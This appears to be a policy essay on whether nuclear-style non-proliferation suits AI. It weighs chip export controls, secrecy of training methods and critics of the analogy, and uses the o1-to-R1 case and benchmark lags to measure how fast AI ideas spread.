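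Stolen weights give a thief one working model, which he can run or modify at once without doing any research. A stolen idea is of no use until he builds a model with it, but he can use it in every model he builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had learned this technique before its developers published it could have made each of its later models much more useful. For this reason, they think some ideas are strategically worth more than any single model.

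A group needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a training recipe. Without them, it can do little except sell the recipe to someone better equipped, and even a well-equipped rival may need more than a written recipe. DeepSeek relied on both algorithms and hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that its models competed with leading American ones despite using about a tenth of the compute and budget, partly because of better algorithms. The company put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million. But that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

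What to guard therefore depends on the rival. A terrorist group with a few chips would gain far more from stolen weights than from a new way to train large models. China has its own chips, engineers and laboratories, so ideas could help it for years. Guarding training ideas is thus mainly a policy for competition between great powers. Chip controls make it more effective because a rival with less hardware can do less with the ideas it learns.

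### Restricting the research itself

Some advocates would go beyond protecting existing secrets and stop researchers from discovering new ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with such a ban. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI that far exceeds human abilities. He also co-wrote the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence that would restrict sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

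Aschenbrenner wanted to preserve an American lead, whereas Scher wants all countries to halt, including the United States. He wants a treaty to cover ideas as well as chips because, if it held only compute fixed, improving data and algorithms would let developers do more each year with the chips they were still allowed.

Scher lists 28 measures that could support a ban, including keeping existing algorithms and data from spreading. He admits that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. If companies did protect them, a secret project would have to rely on what the open-source community knew, which he thinks is perhaps several months behind the frontier. That would delay the project at first, but over time no one could be sure that it hadn't caught up. He ranks this measure last of the three in its group.

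The legal precedent Scher cites is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to review it. An equivalent rule for AI would have to specify which research counts. Scher deliberately leaves this question open, but it is difficult because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train will usually do the same for a harmless one.

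Enforcing a ban on new research would be harder still. Around half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100 chips or their equivalent, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them, since many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. There are also probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

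Scher thinks the most useful measures are mostly traditional. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and automated tools would review the code at known laboratories. Inspectors could also check training runs in large, registered data centres for methods unknown before the ban. A secret team might then discover a new method on a few hidden chips but be unable to use it on the biggest machines. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

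Monitoring researchers would also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. Human researchers are few and hard to replace, but anyone with the weights can run as many copies of an AI researcher as their chips allow. Scher writes that once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need only compute. A government that wanted to stop new ideas would then have to find the chips.

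## The case against the weapons comparison

Advocates of chip controls and advocates of secrecy disagree about what to withhold from a rival, but both think withholding something is worthwhile. A third group thinks neither form of denial carries over from weapons. They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, useful in almost any kind of work, and that companies sell it to anyone who will pay. They think denial can delay a rival only a little at best, so they want governments to put most of their effort into preparing for a world in which many people have powerful AI.

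### Many uses and many developers

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and that the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is still the bomb. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or military but not weapons, such as tools that help officers make decisions. Their argument runs:

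1. Non-proliferation suits a technology whose main strategic use is a weapon.
2. AI is useful in nearly every industry and is not itself a weapon.
3. So governments should not model AI policy on non-proliferation.

This shows that withholding AI has drawbacks, but not that governments can't do it. They already restrict exports of many goods with civilian uses. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to physics doctorates, which also help a country build a bomb but aren't regulated like weapons. The comparison works for a chatbot that explains textbook physics, but it is weaker for a system that could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon, though Horowitz and Kahn are unsure whether that danger is real.

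Their argument about developers bears more directly on whether denial can work. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, in which countries that control nuclear materials decide who gets them:

1. An export cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get without them.
2. AI has no such input. Smugglers move chips, Chinese firms may learn to make them, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and anyone can copy software.
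3. So a cartel cannot stop AI from spreading.

Klyman and Piliero reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think governments can control compute, because few countries make powerful enough chips. But they consider it next to impossible to keep a finished model from spreading, because so many firms and countries develop AI and no government has a monopoly on the talent or know-how. When they wrote in 2024, many models one generation behind the best were free to download.

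The disagreement over chips is mostly one of degree. Even Ansari expects the window for controlling chips to narrow, and Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls give a country some time before competitors catch up. Horowitz and Kahn can therefore defend the claim that no country controls an AI input for long, but that claim rules out only permanent denial, not temporary control.

Critics of the comparison also argue that nuclear weapons have binary value. Even an old and crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A rival with second-best AI therefore still gets much of the benefit, so staying ahead is worth less. But a leader can gain something by delaying a rival's AI without stopping it, whereas a bomb program that finishes three years late still produces a bomb.

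### No line between safe and dangerous products

A nuclear power station can run without weapons-grade uranium or separated plutonium. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis. The partner gets fuel for ordinary reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. They see nothing similar in AI:

1. Non-proliferation is easier when countries can have the peaceful benefits without the steps that lead to a weapon.
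2. No such step separates a harmless AI model from a harmful one. A model that helps chemists develop a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.
3. So a government cannot share the benefits of AI and withhold the dangers, as it can with nuclear power.

Civilian and military nuclear technology were not fully separate. Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). The program also produced many of the nuclear controls that exist today.

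AI companies can instead draw a line between users. A company that runs a model on its own servers can answer a chemist and refuse a terrorist, when it can tell them apart. It loses that control once someone else has the weights, because a model's safeguards can easily be removed. The argument is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for models whose weights companies keep private.

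### Who pays for denial

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor urge governments to reject non-proliferation. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They defend the policy conclusion at more length in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where their main concern is who bears the cost:

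1. A limit on who may have a general-purpose tool takes it from everyone outside the permitted group, and most of them would have used it harmlessly.
2. The few who intend harm can get something equivalent within months, because openly available models follow closely behind the best ones.
3. So the public bears most of the cost, while dangerous people lose little.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues likewise warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting how AI develops and spreads impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, but they still think some targeted restrictions are justified. For example, a company could check who is asking before it offers help with advanced virology. That would inconvenience some biologists and hardly anyone else, so the objection about lost benefits is weak against a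 control this narrow.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that controls would stay narrow. They consider chip export controls modest, but such controls don't stop anyone from downloading a model. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then license new releases, and perhaps limit researchers' movement. This escalation is not inevitable, since the American government eventually dropped most of its export controls on encryption. But few advocates of denial say where they would stop, and it is reasonable to ask them.

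Narayanan and Kapoor also think that relying on denial makes a society fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws, just as computers running Microsoft Windows once shared flaws that let worms spread among them. Fewer researchers will have the deep access needed to study the models' safety. And if the weights leak, a country that counted on denial may have no other defence ready.

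### A threshold that keeps getting cheaper

Helen Toner takes the danger more seriously than Horowitz and Kahn do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society is not ready for them. But she disagrees that the remedy is to keep such AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

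Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning whatever systems are most capable at a given time, and those that target a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Advocates of chip controls concede that a given capability needs less compute over time. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later, so controls on large clusters will eventually fail to keep a fixed capability from terrorists.

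She illustrates this with an imagined history of the bomb in which engineers keep finding ways to make a nuclear weapon from less uranium. At first, governments could watch large stocks of uranium and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspectors would have to intrude on more people over time and would still stop fewer bombs.

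This is a better argument than the claim that AI has no scarce input, because it explains how controls can fail even while the best chips are scarce. It is also consistent with chip controls being useful in some cases. Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

For fixed capabilities, she wants governments to use what she calls the adaptation buffer:

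adaptation buffer = date a capability becomes widely available − date defenders can clearly see it coming

Suppose a company's tests show in January that its new model could help a novice attack a power grid, and open models will match it the following January. Electricity companies then have 12 months to prepare. They would have 18 if developers of open models waited another six months. A test that detected the danger six months earlier would also give them 18 months, without delaying users' access to open models.

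### What these critics would do instead

The critics reject non-proliferation as a general framework, but they differ on how much denial can achieve and what should replace it.

| Critics | What denial can do | What governments should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Buy a window before competitors catch up | Work through existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines and civil aviation |
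| Klyman and Piliero | Limit who can build the most advanced models | Agree on rules of conduct and require risk assessments before release |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Delay wide access by a few months at most | Invest in resilience |
| Toner | Delay dangerous capabilities and limit who builds the largest clusters | Use the delay to prepare defences |

Klyman and Piliero draw on agreements that limit what states do but not what they own. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but promised not to operate them dangerously close together. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could agree to limit AI in influence operations and to notify each other before large training runs. Such promises do not depend on controlling a technology, so they can outlast changes in it. But a government may struggle to tell whether its rival is keeping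 a promise about influence operations, which states usually conduct in secret.

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. To guard against cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying experts to find and report flaws, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. These defences help whether an attacker uses a stolen model, a free one or no AI at all.

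Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from software security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools called fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs and find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained from these tools because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But an AI agent may also exploit the flaws it finds, which a fuzzer can't do, so this history may understate the future risk. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

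Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could also backfire. They favour open model releases but concede that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue such releases cautiously and be ready to change course. They think early warning systems and whistleblower protections would help however AI develops.

Resilience does little to address competition between states. Better-defended American hospitals, for example, would not make China's armed forces less capable. Someone who worries mainly about a rival's military lead can agree with Kapoor and Narayanan about misuse and still want chip controls.

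### Four earlier technologies

If nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison, another technology might be a better one. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, compares the governance of nuclear technology with that of the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He rates each on the characteristics he thinks matter most for governing it:

| Characteristic | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
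|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical items to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratings for genetic engineering describe the field around 1975. Researchers everywhere had voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume safely.

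Vermeer concludes that AI resembles several earlier technologies but matches none of them, and he thinks the right model depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical items that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear agency could work. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the example of genetic engineering to that of encryption, where export controls hurt American companies and failed to stop determined users.

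If Toner is right, a single capability could move from one of these situations to another. When it is new, only someone with an enormous cluster can build it, so nuclear-style controls might work. A few years later it is cheap to build, and those controls no longer work. Chip controls would then be a temporary measure while other defences were developed.

But genetic engineering is not a reassuring model for the later stage. The Asilomar pause worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about the risks, and AI researchers do not. Vermeer points out that many signers of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored it themselves. Even in genetics, a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had produced the first gene-edited babies, against his country's rules.

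### Can a bad analogy still be useful?

Hatz replies that critics of the nuclear comparison often misunderstand its purpose. Writers in the works she reviewed use it to find policies to copy, but also to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and get ambitious proposals considered. None of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

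The same reply applies to individual mechanisms. Whether a few suppliers can withhold chips depends on who makes them and how easily a buyer can find substitutes, not on whether AI is a weapon. The general-purpose objection is therefore much more relevant to the downsides of denial than to whether it would work. But Hatz's defence also has a drawback. If the nuclear record is useful both where AI resembles it and where it does not, we need separate evidence about AI to decide which lessons to apply.

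Another reply is that a delay of even a few months can be worthwhile, since it might let software companies fix the most serious flaws in their products before attackers have the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this and support testing models before release if it gives defenders time to prepare. They worry that governments will rely on the delay and neglect the preparation, making the damage greater when denial fails. Horowitz and Kahn similarly say that creating a nuclear-style agency would take effort away from more practical measures.

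Neither Kapoor and Narayanan nor Bernardi and colleagues show that denying rivals AI leads governments to invest less in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lack of investment to the American government being bad at ordinary policymaking, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Abandoning chip controls would not fix that. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, and a government could reasonably do both.

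The critics are least confident about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that non-proliferation might even be necessary if AI became superintelligent. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to them, objects that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence unproven but allow that it could give whoever builds it a lasting advantage. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that society could adapt to machines smarter than we are. She also warns that if AI advances very quickly, the adaptation buffer may be too short to prevent disaster.

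## How fast AI ideas spread

People who doubt that secrecy can work for AI often say that AI ideas spread in months, whereas weapons knowledge took years. To support the claim about weapons, they usually cite the dates of countries' first nuclear tests.

| Country | First nuclear test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
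| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 |

### What the test dates measure

These dates show when whole programs succeeded, not when each country learned how a bomb works. A government also had to decide it wanted a bomb, find uranium, build reactors or enrichment plants, and run them long enough to make the fissile material. China's leaders made that decision only in January 1955, so about half of China's 19 years had passed before its program began.

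The Soviet Union had the most important ideas behind the atomic bomb before the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before that test. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the design but still took four years, mostly because the Soviet Union had little uranium and no reactor to make plutonium. Its first production reactor started up in June 1948, and it tested the bomb 14 months later. Britain needed more than five years after its government decided to build a bomb, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

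The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have given the United States only that much extra time, not the whole four years.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how fast a weapons idea spreads, because a country that already had atomic bombs mainly lacked one compact idea, using one nuclear explosion to set off another. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it in early 1951. Soviet physicists reached it in the spring of 1954 and tested a bomb based on it in November 1955, three years after the Americans. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and needed eight more years to get a hydrogen bomb, though it was also short of enriched uranium for part of that time.

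Some weapons ideas took years to spread, even among well-funded rivals with excellent physicists. One likely reason is that guesses were hard to check. A Soviet physicist with a promising design needed a nuclear test to be sure it worked. Judging by Barnett's figures, an AI researcher can often test an idea on a few chips.

### Laws against publishing

American law also helped keep weapons ideas secret. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

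The 1954 version of the act kept this "born secret" rule, which applies even to people who have never seen a classified document. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate. He designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources, and the government classified his work.

The best-known test of the rule was a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a writer for the magazine *The Progressive*, had pieced together how the bomb worked from public material and interviews with scientists and officials. The government conceded that the individual facts were public but argued that nobody had put them together before. Zhang and Henderson recount that a judge agreed, with some apprehension, to block publication.

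The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, and no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. Even so, the central idea of the hydrogen bomb had stayed out of public view for 28 years. This is the strongest historical evidence that a government can protect a very small idea, although by then four other countries had worked it out or obtained it.

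The government had much less success with encryption. In the early 1990s, American rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon reached the internet and other countries, and customs officials investigated him for three years without charging him.

The rules did not cover books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a textbook on cryptography but refused him permission to export a floppy disk with the same code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

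Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules more directly. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government began letting people export publicly available source code after merely notifying officials.

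Controls on published code failed mainly because a copy cost almost nothing and worked as soon as someone compiled it. Foreigners could also write their own code. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. By then the controls were mostly reducing American companies' sales.

Export controls on encryption did have some effect on ordinary users. For years, American companies sold foreigners web browsers limited to 40-bit keys, which allow only about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities. A French student broke one in eight days in 1995. The government could therefore temporarily weaken the encryption most people abroad used, but it could not keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it.

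AI methods are legally closer to encryption than to bomb designs. American export rules generally exclude published information. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI model that reveals how to build a nuclear weapon, but that argument would not cover a better way of training models. Congress could pass a new law, but it would face the same constitutional objections as the encryption rules. Even if the law survived in court, it would not stop companies in China from publishing their methods.

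### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the clearest example of how fast AI ideas spread. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the full version of o1, on 20 January 2025.

OpenAI disclosed the general idea but not the details. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explained that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Charts showed scores on a difficult mathematics contest rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training, and also rising as the model spent longer thinking. OpenAI published a few full samples of the working, but did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, or how it decided which working to reward. Users saw only a summary of the model's working, and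 OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

The charts alone were valuable to a rival. Laboratories have many promising ideas and limited chips, and OpenAI had just shown that this one kept improving results as computing power increased. But outsiders had to guess how it worked, and many guessed wrong. One popular theory was that OpenAI used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, a technique it had published research on in 2023. Another was that o1 searched through many branching lines of thought, much as a chess program searches through moves. Neither technique turned out to be necessary to match o1.

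The wrong guesses did not delay Chinese laboratories for long. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview followed on 28 November, according to Epoch AI's model data.

DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, which it had already applied to a small mathematics model. It probably learned more from OpenAI's release about how much compute was worth using for reinforcement learning than about how to do it. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have developed R1 entirely independently.

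DeepSeek's paper then supplied most of what OpenAI had withheld. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek repeated a simple cycle:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and have it write a group of attempts.
2. Score each attempt on whether the final answer is right and whether the working is in the required format.
3. Compare each score with the rest of the group.
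4. Adjust the model's weights so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses this formula:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are right and score 1 and six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the two right attempts. Earlier methods usually needed another large model to predict how well an attempt should score. This method uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of compute.

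R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during this training. The model also learned to write out longer reasoning and check its own work, without anyone showing it how. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training.

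The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried grading each step and searching through branches, and had given up on both. Reports of failure like this can save other laboratories a great deal of compute. DeepSeek released the weights for anyone to use, but not its training data or training code.

Moonshot AI published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month. It also did not use step-by-step grading or tree search. Two Chinese companies had arrived at similar methods, which is good evidence that these methods were not very hard to find once people knew roughly where to look.

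Once the method was public, it spread much faster. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played an arithmetic game. They confirmed that the method worked, but did not build a rival to R1.

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. That doesn't count the time when OpenAI had the idea but hadn't released a model. Buck Shlegeris notes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that an early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023. OpenAI therefore kept the advantage to itself for at least ten months before the release and about four months after it, so most of its lead came from not showing anyone the product.

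### How far behind the followers are

One case could be unusual, so measurements across many models are useful. Most of these measurements compare closed models, whose weights companies keep private, with open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model, using an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. The lag is the time since that date.

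The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skill at cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where the model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The forum post *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50 percent, to when an open model passes the same score.

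| Source | Test | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Combined index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

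The lower figures are probably too low. Developers can train on the questions in public benchmarks, or on very similar ones, and the difference between the last two rows suggests that open-model developers do this more. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, which its index cannot include.

Epoch's definition of catching up is also generous. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, the 2026 lag rises from four months to six. Another way to check is to start from the difference in scores, which averaged 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so at that rate:

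8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Estimates of how far a single model trails the frontier vary just as much. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On AISI's short cyber tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests.

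It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. The lag on the benchmarks in *How far behind are open models* was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. AISI found that the lag had shrunk on cyber tasks, but warned that open models might not match the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. Later results suggest the warning was reasonable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat earlier open models but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

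Nearly all of these estimates fall between four and ten months. These lags are far shorter than any of the gaps between first nuclear tests, but the AI lags also reflect more than how fast ideas spread.

### Why a capability lag is not an idea lag

A capability lag is the time between the leader's release and the follower's matching release. An idea lag is the time between the leader understanding a method and the follower understanding it, and it can be longer or shorter than the capability lag.

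The capability lag overstates how long an idea took to spread if a follower knows exactly what to do but lacks the chips to do it. Similarly, the Soviet Union had Fuchs's report four years before its 1949 test. A company may also have other priorities, or may have settled the design of its next model before it hears of the idea. Moonshot published its paper on using the Muon optimizer for large models in February 2025. Muon appeared in Z.ai's GLM-4.5 about five months later and in DeepSeek-V4 after 14 months. DeepSeek could read the paper the day it came out, so secrecy caused almost none of its delay.

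The capability lag can also be shorter than the time ideas take to spread. A follower that trains on a stronger model's outputs can reach similar scores without learning how the leader built that model. For this reason, Shlegeris thinks the capability gap understates how far behind open-weight developers are in their algorithms. If leading companies prevented this kind of copying, the measured lag might grow even though their ideas were no more secret than before.

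Release dates can also mislead, because the leader usually has an idea well before it sells a product based on it. For reasoning models, the lag between public releases was four months. But DeepSeek's paper came about 14 months after the first reports of Q*, OpenAI's early work on reasoning. The idea itself may have spread faster than that, because DeepSeek may have understood the main points well before the paper. It had published its algorithm only three months after the Q* reports.

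### How much insiders know

Another approach is to ask how much more people inside the leading companies know than outsiders. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that a job at a frontier company would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn about two and a half months later. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he did not conduct a proper survey.

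This is lower than most of the measured lags, partly because Shlegeris is a well-connected outsider. He hears rumours, talks to company researchers all the time, and sometimes hears what seem to be important leaks. A laboratory in Beijing might have worse sources, or better ones if it employs spies.

He was also asking what would help him make AI safer, not build it. Knowing that a training method exists may be enough to think about its risks, but a competitor wants the settings, the data and a record of what failed. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a rival would gain from stolen research, but better evidence of how quickly the general outline of an idea spreads. He doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", and points out that open models stay fairly close to theirs despite having less compute and worse data.

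Even employees of AI companies learn about other companies mostly through rumour, and they may be wrong about what their competitors know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about its reasoning work while mistakenly assuming that other companies already knew about it.

### Who still publishes

Leading American companies now disclose much less about how they build their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, structure and mix of training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld all of this, along with the training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. The companies seem to keep back the papers that would help competitors most, though these examples don't show that they publish fewer papers overall.

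Meta has also become less open. In 2024 it described Llama 3 in detail and released the weights, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's leading model of April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

Several Chinese companies still publish a great deal. DeepSeek released a technical paper with V4. Moonshot has published its improvements to Muon and its approach to reasoning, and it released the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Z.ai has released papers and weights for its GLM models. These companies usually leave out their training data, though Shlegeris does not consider this omission very important.

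Alibaba has released many Qwen models for download, but Epoch AI's data show that customers can use Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid service. Publishing helps a company that is behind attract users and researchers, so other Chinese companies may also become more secretive if they catch up.

For now, China's leading laboratories share their ideas more freely than America's do. An American company that keeps its methods secret can still learn from DeepSeek's papers, so it loses little by doing so as long as others keep publishing. But it cannot keep secret anything that a Chinese laboratory discovers and publishes first.

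### What secrecy can buy

How long an idea stays secret depends largely on whether people can see it at work in a product. With reasoning models, OpenAI gained at least ten months by keeping the product secret before release, and about four more by keeping the recipe secret afterward. Companies now find it harder to hold back a product for that long. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris doubts that the company could delay a leading model for so long today.

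Secrecy delays rivals very little when several laboratories are working on the same problem. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had worked out how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data before DeepMind published the answer in 2022. Keeping it secret might have delayed smaller laboratories and academics, but it would not have delayed DeepMind's main competitors.

A training trick that leaves no visible trace in the finished model could stay secret for much longer, so the case for guarding ideas is strongest here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights may keep their value for years. This is also where the uncertainty is greatest, because their claim is hard to check when we only know about the secrets that got out. An important method that a company has protected for three years won't appear in any of these figures.

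We can express these delays in compute by assuming that algorithms keep improving threefold a year:

4 months: 3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4 times the compute

14 months: 3^(14/12) ≈ 3.6 times the compute

An average rate like this probably understates the value of an unusually good idea such as reasoning, but both figures are far below the 10 to 100 times that Aschenbrenner expected from successful secrecy. They also depend on the rival learning nothing in the meantime, so the true advantage may be smaller.

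AI ideas seem to spread faster than weapons ideas did, but the difference is smaller than the dates of nuclear tests suggest. The fairest comparisons are the year or two that Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet Union, and the three years it took Soviet physicists to find the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb. The equivalent for a prominent AI idea is between four months and a little over a year.

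That could change if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves. Shlegeris expects that a company with a secure lead would then have less reason to release its best models, and rivals would lose the kind of hint that o1-preview gave DeepSeek. Each month of secrecy would also give the leader a bigger advantage, because it would discover more in that time.

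## Whether having the idea is enough to use it

A rival that understands an idea may still lack the skill to use it. Iraq's enrichment program, for example, floundered until German engineers helped. If AI depends on practical skill as much as enrichment does, a company can lose a secret and keep most of its lead. Otherwise, a leaked document may be nearly as useful to a rival as a defecting engineer.

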